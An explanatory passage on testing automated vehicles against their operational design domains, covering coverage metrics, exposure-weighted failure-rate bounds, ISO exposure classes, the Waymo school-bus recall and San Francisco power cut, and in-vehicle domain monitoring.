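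De Gelder and colleagues include the count per bin in their formula. They label recorded scenarios with tags, such as "truck", and sort them into categories, such as a car cutting in ahead. N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L. If there are |L| tags and |C| categories, and the tester wants n scenarios for every combination, then

coverage(n) = [sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all tags and categories] / (n × |L| × |C|)

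Taking the minimum stops a common combination from making up for a rare one. If the tester wants 100 scenarios of each combination, one with 80,000 scenarios counts as 100, while one with 12 counts as 12.

De Gelder and colleagues want a coverage metric to be a percentage that can reach 100% in practice. Kilometres driven do not qualify, because there is no total to divide by.

### Measuring coverage in recorded traffic

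De Gelder and colleagues tried their formulas on highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that researchers filmed with drones at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Their 18 tags described the surrounding vehicles by type, position, relative speed and movement.

Every combination of tag and category had at least 10 examples, so coverage(10) was 100%. The rarest combination, a lane change by the main vehicle while another vehicle was changing lane to the right, had 12 examples, so coverage(n) fell below 100% for n above 12.

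This is a good result for the chosen tags, but none of them describes the weather, the light or the road, so the 100% is almost irrelevant to whether the data cover the chauffeur's limit on rain. No automated system took part either, so the figure describes only material from which engineers could build tests.

De Gelder and colleagues also asked whether their ten categories captured everything in the recordings. At least one scenario from these categories was taking place at about 75% of the recorded moments. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would have raised this to 100%. The ego vehicle is the one whose driving is being studied. They point out that two very general categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%, without capturing what any other vehicle did. The figure can also rise if the software detects cut-ins that never happened.

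Another check was whether each nearby vehicle played a main part in at least one scenario. Every vehicle within 10 m ahead in the same lane did, but some between 10 and 15 m ahead did not. Those were in front of the vehicle that the ego vehicle was following, typically in a traffic jam. Vehicles two lanes away never did, because none of the ten categories involved them. Results like these are more useful than the overall percentage because they show engineers which category to add.

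A list of tags does not easily capture how several road users are arranged. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents each traffic scene as a graph whose points are road users and whose connections record whether one is leading, following or alongside another, or travelling in the opposite direction. The paper defines 18 small patterns, such as a car with one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, and uses a program to search for each pattern inside larger scenes.

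They compared 17,000 real scenes from six US cities with 2,050 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. Overall coverage was 62%, which appears to be the share of road users that belonged to at least one of the patterns. The comparison of individual patterns is more informative:

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
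| Vehicle ahead leaving the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

A developer who tested only in these simulated scenes would have plenty of evidence about following another car but very little about the last pattern, although all three patterns occurred. There could also be gaps within a pattern. Among the simulated scenes with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, too few had the one alongside travelling at 12–15 m/s.

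Mühlenstädt and Bause report even larger gaps for pairs of patterns, such as following and overtaking together, which occurred in 15.2% of real scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. But overtaking is not among their 18 listed patterns, so it is unclear what these figures measure. Mühlenstädt and Bause generated the simulated scenes with their own script, so the gaps are weak evidence of what CARLA could produce with better instructions.

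They also trained a neural network to turn each scene into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. This method can find near-duplicates and unusual scenes without anyone defining the patterns first. But it doesn't give an obvious total to divide by, so it is better for finding gaps than for calculating a coverage percentage.

### Planned tests and usable tests

A simulator may not produce the conditions a tester requests. This matters more with newer simulators based on world models, AI systems that generate a driving environment and continue it in response to the vehicle's actions. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a tester requests a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with no pedestrian.

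Test coverage can be requested, realised or valid. Requested coverage counts the conditions the tester asked for. Realised coverage counts those that actually occurred. Valid coverage also excludes duplicates and failures caused by the simulator. If a tester requests ten conditions, eight occur and six of those produce usable evidence, realised coverage is 80% and valid coverage is 60%.

Cui and colleagues requested 360 runs from the DriveArena simulator, using two driving programs, two run lengths and six descriptions of the conditions. Of these, 304 were completed in full and 56 only in part. One of the driving programs, UniAD, completed 84 of 90 runs of 5 seconds but only 58 of 90 runs of 7.5 seconds. These figures don't indicate which program drives more safely. Cui and colleagues also don't treat them as evidence of visual realism, so a completed run in "night rain" may not have looked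 much like night rain.

Invalid results were a bigger problem in a separate set of 1,219 simulated events that looked dangerous. They classified 690 of them, or 57%, as artefacts, for example an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulator's map. They then compared ways of selecting 100 events from this set:

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
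| Coverage only | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing events only to increase coverage gave the highest percentage, but more than half of the selected events were worthless as evidence. WM-Cov avoided them with very little loss of coverage. Its selection formula already subtracts points for events with a high artefact score, which makes its perfect score less impressive. In a check of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of them, mostly because of disagreements over what counted as a duplicate. Agreement on the artefact labels was good.

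WM-Cov's coverage figure is a weighted average of single-value and pairwise coverage, which can hide the depth problem. With equal weights, the four tests in the ten-attribute example would score (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%, and a reader could not tell from this number that the tests missed three-quarters of the pairs.

Cui and colleagues also propose that testers stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and no required bin is empty. This is a sensible way to use limited testing resources, but a lack of new failures does not show that few remain on real roads, because the simulator may keep producing the same kinds of situation.

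### Why covering conditions does not cover behaviour

One domain allows any number of scenarios, so tests in which road users behave differently can cover exactly the same bins. For example, two tests might both take place at a crossroads in dry daylight, with a pedestrian who waits on the pavement in one and steps out in front of the car in the other.

The domain also leaves out what the automated vehicle is supposed to do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), engineers at the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, try to fill this gap in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* with a taxonomy of 21 behaviours. Eight are for highways, eight for cities and five for depots. They include changing lane, obeying traffic signals, turning left across oncoming traffic and lining up with a loading bay.

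Shinde and colleagues distinguish a behaviour from a competency, which also specifies the operating conditions and the criteria for success. "Change lane" is a behaviour, and "change lane in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap" becomes a competency once the tester adds measurable pass criteria. Shinde and colleagues generate test scenarios by combining each behaviour with conditions from the six-layer model that Scholtes and colleagues described.

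In their worked example, an automated vehicle on a three-lane highway must change lanes at night in the rain because its path is blocked. Another vehicle is cutting into the target lane, with an initial time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. To pass the test, the automated vehicle must keep a large enough gap, stay within a limit on sideways acceleration, and settle near the centre of the new lane within three seconds. The required gap is larger than in good conditions, by an illustrative 20%, so the weather changes the pass criterion as well as the test conditions.

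Coverage is much harder when tests must include behaviours as well as conditions. Combining 21 behaviours with the 40 single values in the ten-attribute example gives 840 pairs of behaviour and condition. Four tests with one behaviour each cover at most 40 of these pairs, or about 5%. Some pairs make no sense, such as docking at a loading bay on a motorway, but many are relevant. Shinde and colleagues know of no published metric for how well a set of scenarios covers a set of behaviours, and leave developing one to future work.

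The December 2025 recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, involved this kind of behaviour. Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for these buses because children may be crossing.

The recall does not establish what Waymo had tested beforehand, but a count of conditions could miss such a problem. A test in which the car follows a moving school bus down a street in daylight covers the bins for the street, the light and the type of vehicle, but does not check whether the car stops when the bus does. Even a test with a stopped bus could miss the problem if it only required the car to avoid a collision, since a car can illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone. To catch the problem, the tester has to include the bus's signals in the scenario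 and require a legal stop to pass.

The list of 21 behaviours would not necessarily have helped. It includes responding to emergency vehicles and yielding the right of way, but has no entry for school buses. Shinde and colleagues describe the list as illustrative and incomplete, so lists of behaviours can be missing entries, just as lists of attributes can.

### What a coverage figure supports

Coverage supports negative claims best. If a developer has covered 25% of the pairs, then 75% are untested, whatever one assumes about which conditions are equivalent. Positive claims need more premises. Suppose the developer runs the 28 pairwise tests and the vehicle passes them all. The table lists the claims the developer might make, from most to least supported. Each claim also needs the premises in the rows above it.

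| Claim | Further premises |
|---|---|
| The tests reached every listed pair of conditions | The requested conditions actually occurred, and the records are accurate |
| The vehicle passed a valid test for every listed pair | The pass criteria include everything the vehicle had to do, and no result is a simulator artefact |
| The vehicle would pass other tests with the same pairs | Conditions within each bin are equivalent, and the remaining conditions do not change the result |
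| The vehicle can handle its whole domain | The taxonomy has no important gaps, and the tests include all relevant behaviour by the vehicle and other road users |
| The vehicle is safe enough for a particular city | Its domain covers the city's conditions, and the remaining failures are rare and mild enough to accept |

A developer can check the first two claims against test records. The third goes beyond those records and introduces most of the uncertainty. More tests at new points inside the bins can support it, and a single failure at one of those points can refute it. The fourth also depends on conditions and behaviours that may not be on anyone's list.

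Even a perfect count of bins is not enough for the fifth. A vehicle that passes in 39 of 40 bins has a pass rate of 97.5%, but it could fail on nearly half its trips if the remaining bin is "night".

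## What can be claimed about how often conditions occur?

To find out how many trips a failed bin such as "night" affects, a developer needs to know the exposure, which is how often, or for what share of its operation, the vehicle meets each condition. A taxonomy lists light rain and cloudbursts but does not include how common either is. BSI's statement that all attributes are equally important is reasonable advice for writing a domain statement, since a rare condition can still be dangerous, but it is not a basis for calculating risk.

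ASAM promises more in its concept paper for OpenODD, which states that using the specification will make it possible to quantify the exposure of attribute values statistically. The paper's later chapters leave much of this work to the user, who has to find statistics for the target country or label recordings from many test drives, then split each attribute into bins, count the cases in each bin and divide by the total. ASAM's table of methods has only "n/a for now" for combinations, such as a motorway at night in the rain. OpenODD would thus let users record an exposure figure and fetch it from a database, but would not supply the figure. ASAM's summary of version 1.0.0 mentions neither exposure nor probability.

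One of the concept paper's examples calculates how often the weather in Germany would suit a system that can drive in anything except snow. The code fetches the frequency of snowfall in 2020 from an outside database and subtracts it from 1. The result is the share of suitable weather, but both trial syntaxes name it the percentage of *unsuitable* weather. If it snowed 3% of the time, the code would label 97% of the weather unsuitable. Even with the right name, the figure would describe the weather over Germany, which may differ from the weather on the trips people make.

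### From exposure to a failure rate

With exposure figures, a developer can combine results from different conditions into one overall failure rate:

F = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ + eᵤpᵤ

Here the exposure eᵢ is the share of trips in condition i, and pᵢ is the share of those trips on which the vehicle fails. The last term is for conditions that nobody has listed. The exposures must add up to 100%, so each trip has to belong to exactly one condition. If the weather changes, a trip could count under the heaviest rain during the trip. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs* proposes the same kind of sum, adding the risks of component scenarios to get the risk of the whole domain.

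Suppose a robotaxi has completed 30,000 dry trips, 3,000 wet trips and 30 trips in cloudbursts, all without a failure. Its true failure rates may still be above zero. The calculation for repeated tests in one bin also works for trips. It gives the "rule of three": after n independent trips without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

| Condition | Trips without failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Exposure | Contribution to total |
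|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 30,000 | 0.0001 | 90% | 0.000090 |
| Wet | 3,000 | 0.001 | 9.9% | 0.000099 |
| Cloudburst | 30 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.000100 |
| Total | 33,030 | | 100% | 0.000289 |

The summed limit is about 0.00029, or one failure in roughly 3,500 trips. Cloudbursts contribute as much to it as dry weather does, because the robotaxi has made so few test trips in them.

If the company moves to a city where 1% of trips involve a cloudburst and 89.1% are dry, the limit rises to about 0.0012, or one failure in roughly 840 trips, even though the vehicle, the tests and the taxonomy are unchanged. Another 270 clean trips in cloudbursts would bring the limit back to 0.00029, while another 30,000 clean dry trips would barely lower it. If the company instead treated the three conditions as equally common, the limit would be 0.034, more than a hundred times the original figure.

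The 95% confidence applies to each of the three limits separately. Each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. The confidence for the sum is therefore at least 85%, or about 86% if the three sets of trips are independent. To guarantee 95% for the sum, the tester can calculate each limit at 98.3% confidence, using about 4.1/n instead of 3/n.

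Adding separate limits is also more cautious than necessary, because it assumes that the vehicle was very lucky in all three conditions at once. Since no trip failed, the tester can instead find the highest overall failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of completing 33,030 trips without a failure. This rate is three times the largest ratio of exposure to test trips, which in both cities is the ratio for cloudbursts.

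| Method | Guaranteed confidence | Cloudbursts on 0.1% of trips | Cloudbursts on 1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add three 95% limits | 85% | 0.00029 | 0.0012 |
| Add three 98.3% limits | 95% | 0.00039 | 0.0016 |
| Calculate one limit for all trips | 95% | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The last method gives the lowest limits but is the most sensitive to the exposure figure. If there are ten times as many cloudbursts, the limit is ten times as high.

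All these figures assume no unlisted conditions. If such conditions affect 0.1% of trips and nobody knows how the vehicle copes with them, its failure rate on those trips could be as high as 100%. The last term of the formula could then add as much as 0.001, more than three times the original total of 0.00029. Developers can reduce this problem by drawing test trips at random from real operation instead of building tests from the taxonomy, because unlisted conditions will then turn up about as often as they do in use.

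### Where exposure figures come from

Weather records go back decades, so they contain rare events that a new fleet has never encountered. But they include weather whether or not anyone was driving in it. If people wait for heavy rain to pass before setting off, the records overstate how many trips take place in it.

Road maps have a similar weakness. ASAM suggests comparing two systems' domains by the share of German roads on which each system could operate. Without traffic figures, a kilometre of quiet lane would count as much as a kilometre of busy ring road.

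Fleet logs are the most direct source because they record actual trips, but they cover only the conditions in which the company chose to operate. If a service stops during cloudbursts, its logs will show zero exposure to them. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) measures exposure as the expected number of encounters with a type of scenario per hour of driving, and counts these encounters in recorded data. The method assumes that the recordings come from the conditions in the system's ODD.

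Many recordings are of human drivers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, warns that such data may not fit automated vehicles because these vehicles may drive differently from humans. For example, other drivers might cut in more often ahead of a car that leaves a long gap. Exposure to cut-ins would then depend partly on the system under test, and a software update could change it.

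How often a condition occurs also depends on whether it is measured as a share of time or a share of trips. Suppose it rains at cloudburst rates 0.1% of the time, in bursts of ten minutes. A thousand hours then contain six bursts. A one-hour trip meets a burst if it starts during the hour before the burst or during the burst itself, a window of 70 minutes. Six such windows cover 420 of the 60,000 minutes, so about 0.7% of trips meet a cloudburst. Using the weather service's 0.1% in a formula for trips would underestimate the exposure sevenfold. With 0.7%, the summed limit in the first city would be about 0.0009 instead of 0.00029.

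An error in exposure can also change which vehicles pass a test. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose a framework for approving vehicles in which a regulator sets a tolerable rate λ for harmful events per hour. If a vehicle meets a type of scenario e times per hour, the share of those encounters that may end in harm is

acceptable share = λ / e

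Suppose the tolerable rate is one severe event in 10 million hours. If the scenario occurs once an hour, the vehicle may fail in one of every 10 million encounters, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million tests without a failure. If the scenario occurs once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle may fail in one of every 10,000 encounters, and about 30,000 such tests are enough. But if that estimate is wrong and the scenario occurs once in 100 hours, a vehicle that only just meets this standard will cause ten times the tolerable number of severe events. Myers and Saigol treat exposure (how often the scenario occurs) as an input that somebody else will calculate.

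Myers and Saigol also show how large the grey area is for common scenarios. In their example, the acceptable share of severe outcomes is one in 10 million, and the vehicle completes 10 million simulated tests without one. A vehicle exactly at the limit would do this 37% of the time, so even a perfect result is not enough to show that the vehicle is safe. Two severe outcomes would not prove it unsafe either, because a vehicle at the limit would have two or more 26% of the time. Myers and Saigol give this probability as 18%, which is the chance of exactly two, but their conclusion still holds.

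Their tolerable rate applies to each scenario type separately. If someone splits "pedestrian crosses the road" into ten types, the vehicle could cause up to ten times as many severe events in total and still pass. To prevent this, the regulator would have to fix the list of scenario types or divide one overall allowance among them.

### Exposure classes in ISO 26262

Car makers already rate exposure under ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions. They combine each hazard with a driving situation, such as unintended acceleration near a pedestrian crossing, and rate the combination for severity, exposure and controllability (how easily the driver or someone else can avoid the harm). *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) lists the exposure classes as "incredible" (E0), very low (E1), low (E2), medium (E3) and high (E4).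 ASAM summarises E3 as 1–10% of average operating time and E4 as more than 10%.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the safety measures. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. The table shows the levels that *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives for hazards with the worst ratings for both severity and controllability.

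| Exposure class | Required level |
|---|---|
| E1 | ASIL A |
| E2 | ASIL B |
| E3 | ASIL C |
| E4 | ASIL D |

These classes are too coarse for the failure-rate formula. In the city with more storms, the exposure is 1% for cloudbursts and 9.9% for other rain, if the shares of trips are also shares of operating time, so both are E3. If cloudbursts became as common as other rain, their class would stay the same, but their contribution to the failure rate would grow nearly tenfold. The classes still suit ISO 26262, which uses them to choose a level of rigour and doesn't need a precise rate.

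*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how engineers often take the classes from standard tables, such as those of the German car industry association. A table of averages can be badly wrong for a vehicle with a fixed route. Becker and colleagues point out that driving over railway tracks might be rare for vehicles in general, but a bus with a level crossing on its route does it on every run. They found no guidance on this in ISO 26262. They used national averages themselves because they were not studying a particular route, but a shuttle company that knows its route should use figures for that route.

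Describing a situation in too much detail can also lower the rating. Suppose engineers assess brake failure on a steep hill, at night, in heavy rain, with pedestrians nearby. Each condition may be fairly common, but the combination is rare and so gets a low exposure class. Yet the same brake failure would be dangerous on that hill in dry daylight. Becker and colleagues note that ISO 26262 requires situations to be defined broadly enough to avoid lowering the safety level like this.

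ISO 21448, which covers hazards without a malfunction, reuses the term "exposure" and adds "occurrence", the probability of meeting a triggering condition. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises both ISO standards for not formally defining occurrence. The distinction is still useful. For a camera that low sun can blind, occurrence is how often the sun is low and straight ahead, while exposure is how often a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires developers to account for the dependence between the two. If many children walk to school while the sun is low, the dangerous combination is more common than it would be if the two were independent.

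### Why exposures cannot be multiplied

The exposure to two conditions together is the product of their separate exposures only if the conditions are independent, and road conditions rarely are. Suppose the temperature is below freezing on 5% of trips and there is ice on the road on 2%. Multiplying gives 0.1%, but ice mostly forms when it is freezing, so the true figure is probably close to 2%.

The correct formula uses a conditional probability:

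P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The separate exposures of two conditions only limit how often they can occur together. If 30% of trips are at night and 10% are in the rain, between 0% and 10% are in the rain at night. The figure would be 3% if the conditions were independent, but finding the actual figure requires data on the two together. ASAM acknowledges that exposures are not generally independent, so it wants a table of probabilities for combinations. For ten attributes with four values each, that table would have more than a million entries, and even a large fleet would have no data for most of them.

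BSI's note that attributes "may have interdependence" doesn't support claims about how often conditions occur. Its example, a lower maximum speed in rain, is a rule about what the vehicle may do, not a measure of how often it rains on fast roads.

Rare events also tend to cluster, which an average rate does not show. ASAM's concept paper includes an optional label, P8, for conditions that occur less than once in 100 million hours. A domain that excludes motorways with pedestrians could use P8 to include a motorway where pedestrians are that rare. The rate comes from outside sources, such as regional statistics, so the system does not leave its domain every time a sensor briefly reports a pedestrian. But ASAM mentions that people may be on a motorway because of an accident or a traffic jam. Just after a crash, several people could be standing on the road while the regional average is still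 below the limit.

The label would also be very hard to justify. By the rule of three, showing that pedestrians appear less than once in 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours of observation with no pedestrian seen. A thousand cars recording day and night would need 34 years to collect that much.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off electricity to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the affected area. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Traffic lights, connectivity and traffic belong to three different branches of BSI's taxonomy, but the fire changed all three. Multiplying their separate exposures, as if they were independent, would have put the probability of such an evening near zero.

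Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

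Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission a timeline. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes there. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials said at a hearing in March that people had to move more than 60 cars. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals would not give a failure rate, because the stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion and other causes.

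A simple model shows why the average exposure was a poor guide. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each of which needs remote help 1% of the time, and the staff can help 20 cars at once. If the cars need help independently, about eight will need it at any moment, and there will almost never be more than 20. Now suppose each car's exposure is still 1%, but it comes entirely from citywide power cuts that affect every car. The staff then have nothing to do 99% of the time, but all 800 cars need help at once during the other 1%.

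The failure-rate formula gives each condition a fixed failure rate, so it can't account for failures that depend on what other vehicles are doing. At a dark traffic light, the chance of a long stop depended on how many other Waymo cars were also at dark lights. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, and suggested that the gridlock might be hard to clear if developers treat each vehicle as independent. Tests of one car at one dark junction could have gone perfectly without revealing the problem. Waymo says its confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages.

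Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. In taxonomy terms, it has added an attribute for a regional power cut, which it now treats separately from a single broken traffic light.

Clustering also weakens test evidence. Waymo learned a lot about dark junctions from the 7,000 crossings, but they all came from one citywide outage. If the 30 cloudburst trips in the example also took place in a single storm, they might provide little more evidence than one observation. One success only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 95%. Using that failure rate for cloudbursts would raise the summed limit in the first city from 0.00029 to about 0.0011.

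### Probabilistic models of a domain

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) tries to add the missing probabilities to the taxonomy itself. He starts with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs and recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

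Wiesbrock objects to relying on combinatorial methods, such as pairwise testing, for machine-learning systems because the mix of tests they produce does not reflect how often each combination occurs. He argues that these systems will always make some mistakes, so testers have to judge them by their failure rate in use.

Wiesbrock's solution is a "probabilistically extended ontology" (PEON), which divides the domain into classes of situations and gives each class a probability. The user specifies how common each value of an attribute is by itself, and writes functions that describe how attributes affect each other, for example how temperature depends on the season. An algorithm then calculates the combined probabilities, so the user doesn't have to enter one for every combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, where the types of track, the signals and the weather all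 need such descriptions.

Testers can draw random test cases from the finished model, with common situations appearing more often than rare ones, and calculate how many they need for a given level of confidence. The classes should be narrow enough that the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that developers can hardly achieve this systematically, and recommends making the model as detailed as possible.

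PEONs improve on multiplying exposures as if they were independent, and they make the assumptions explicit so that other people can check them. They still need data, because the separate frequencies of rain and darkness don't determine how often it rains at night. The result therefore depends on the function the user chose to connect them. A PEON also assumes that the ontology covers the whole domain, which sets the exposure to unlisted conditions to zero.

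Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none, and reports that even rough models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in his earlier experiments. His argument is plausible for a system's average accuracy, which depends mostly on common situations, but less convincing for rare and dangerous situations. In the robotaxi example, a model that put cloudbursts at 0.1% of trips instead of 1% would make the limit on the failure rate look four times as good as it is. A developer with no model might have been more careful.

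Random sampling also takes many tests to cover rare conditions. If cloudbursts make up 0.1% of trips, it takes about 30,000 random tests to get 30 with a cloudburst. Myers and Saigol prefer to run more tests of difficult scenarios and weight the results by exposure afterwards, while still sampling realistically within each type of scenario. This gives better evidence about rare conditions for the same number of tests, and the tester can recalculate the total if the exposure figures change.

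### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

Once a fleet has driven enough, its developer can count crashes instead of adding up test results. The count reflects how often the fleet met each condition, including conditions that nobody listed. But to judge the result, the developer needs a benchmark, usually human drivers' crash rate, and people may drive in a different mix of conditions.

In an invented example, human drivers in a county have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the city centre. They drive mostly in the suburbs, while a robotaxi fleet drives mostly in the centre.

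| | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human driving | Share of robotaxi driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 2 | 80% | 30% |
| City centre | 6 | 20% | 70% |
| Average human rate with this mix | | 2.8 | 4.8 |

If the robotaxis have three crashes per million miles, their rate is 37.5% lower than the 4.8 that human drivers would have in the same mix of places, though slightly higher than the 2.8 for the county's drivers. Comparing a mostly suburban fleet with the county's drivers would make the fleet look safer than it is. National averages are even less suitable. The UK figure that Myers and Saigol use to illustrate a safety target, 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours of driving, combines motorways, villages and city centres.

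Waymo's crash-rate studies use benchmarks matched to where and when its cars drive, which makes them much better evidence than a comparison with a national or county average. But matching by place and time doesn't necessarily match the weather. If a fleet pauses in storms while people keep driving, part of its advantage comes from avoiding storms. That benefits its passengers, but it doesn't show that the cars drive better in the rain.

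A matched result also applies only to the mix of conditions in which the fleet has driven so far. If the invented robotaxi company expanded into the suburbs, the human benchmark would fall towards two crashes per million miles. The company couldn't tell from the robotaxis' overall average of three whether their own rate would fall as far. It would need separate crash rates for suburbs and centre, and perhaps for night and rain too, which brings back the problem of too few miles in each bin.

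Crash rates also leave out failures that do not end in a crash. In its account of the power cut, Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. The cars that stood at dark junctions that evening would count against this record only if they were involved in a crash. At the hearing Wang reported on, a city supervisor showed video of what he described as fire engines and buses stuck behind the stopped cars.

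## How is a vehicle kept inside its domain, and who checks?

Test results and failure rates for an operational design domain (ODD) apply only while the vehicle is inside it. If the motorway chauffeur has passed every test on dry roads but keeps driving when it starts to rain, those tests provide no evidence about the rest of the trip. The automated driving system (ADS) must therefore detect when conditions no longer fit its domain, and then either return to it or stop safely.

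### From sensing to stopping

The 2022 draft of ISO 34503 describes how this should work:

1. The ADS measures the attributes in its domain in near real time. The values make up the current operational domain (COD), the conditions around the vehicle at this moment.
2. It compares these values with the ODD.
3. It forecasts whether it is about to reach a boundary, early enough to do something about it.
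4. If an exit is close, it switches to a degraded mode with lower performance, asks the user to take over, or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

The ISO standard does not cover monitoring requirements, so it sets no minimum accuracy for the measurements and no maximum delay. It also lets the manufacturer decide where the domain's boundary lies.

Measurement error complicates the comparison. Suppose a domain allows rain below 2.5 mm/h and the sensor is accurate to within 0.5 mm/h. At a reading of 2.2 mm/h, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.7 mm/h. To be sure of staying inside the domain, the ADS has to treat any reading of 2.0 mm/h or more as outside, which makes the usable domain smaller than the written one. An on-board monitor should also treat a missing reading as outside the domain, because the solver that Rafie and colleagues used can fill the gap with a favourable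 value.

A noisy reading near the limit may also cross it repeatedly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers one such case in automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. If the car appears to leave its domain, for example because of a temporary positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside, it can continue immediately. Waiting for confirmation avoids unnecessary stops but delays the response to a real exit. The delay hardly matters at parking speed, but a car travelling at 95 km/h covers 132 m in five seconds.

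### How far ahead the vehicle has to look

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, makes the forecasting problem concrete. When the ADS knows that an exit is coming, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if nobody responds. Except in a severe failure, it has to give the driver at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car, and it should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². At a constant speed v in metres per second, the distance it needs is

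d = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

| Speed | Distance during the 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A map shows where a motorway ends, which a camera may not recognise from half a kilometre away, but it doesn't show rain showers. When something unexpected happens, the ADS issues a takeover request as soon as it detects the change, and the car is outside its domain while the driver gets ready. An ADS whose domain excludes rain could easily drive several hundred metres in it this way. Its makers therefore need evidence that it can handle a wet road for that long, even though they don't claim that it can drive in rain.

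A Level 4 vehicle doesn't have to wait for a driver to take over, so it needs only its braking distance to stop in its lane. It may need much more distance if it has to find somewhere safer, such as a lay-by.

### Rain, fog and ice

Rainfall limits suit weather stations better than cars. A station's gauge measures rain at one point over a period, while a car at 130 km/h covers 2.2 km in a minute. Rain can vary over tens of metres, so the car's one-minute average combines many local rates.

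It also reacts late. Suppose the limit is 10 mm/h, averaged over the last minute, and the car drives from a dry stretch into rain of 20 mm/h. The average takes 30 seconds to reach the limit, by which time the car is 1.1 km into the rain. A shorter average would react sooner but trigger more false exits.

A typical car rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much comes back, which falls when there are drops on the glass. This is good enough for controlling wipers, but it is a poor measure of rainfall rate in millimetres per hour because a moving car also drives into drops. If the drops fall at 5 m/s and the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a vertical pane collects about four times as much water per square metre as the road does, ignoring airflow around the car. Converting the signal into a rainfall rate would require correcting for speed, windscreen slope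 and drop size, and the sensor would still register spray from a lorry as rain.

Visibility is also difficult to measure. BSI's snowfall classes depend on how far a person can see. A camera can estimate this if there is something to look at, such as a lane marking at a known distance, but an empty road at night may have nothing to look at at the distance that matters. Ice is even harder to detect, because a car gets much of its evidence about friction from its wheels slipping, which happens when it is already on the ice.

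Developers can avoid some of this by monitoring their sensors instead of the weather, for example by tracking how far away the camera still detects lane markings. Sensor performance is closer to what safety depends on, but this monitoring can't reveal everything a sensor misses. A camera that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog may register an empty road.

### Clearing roads from a server

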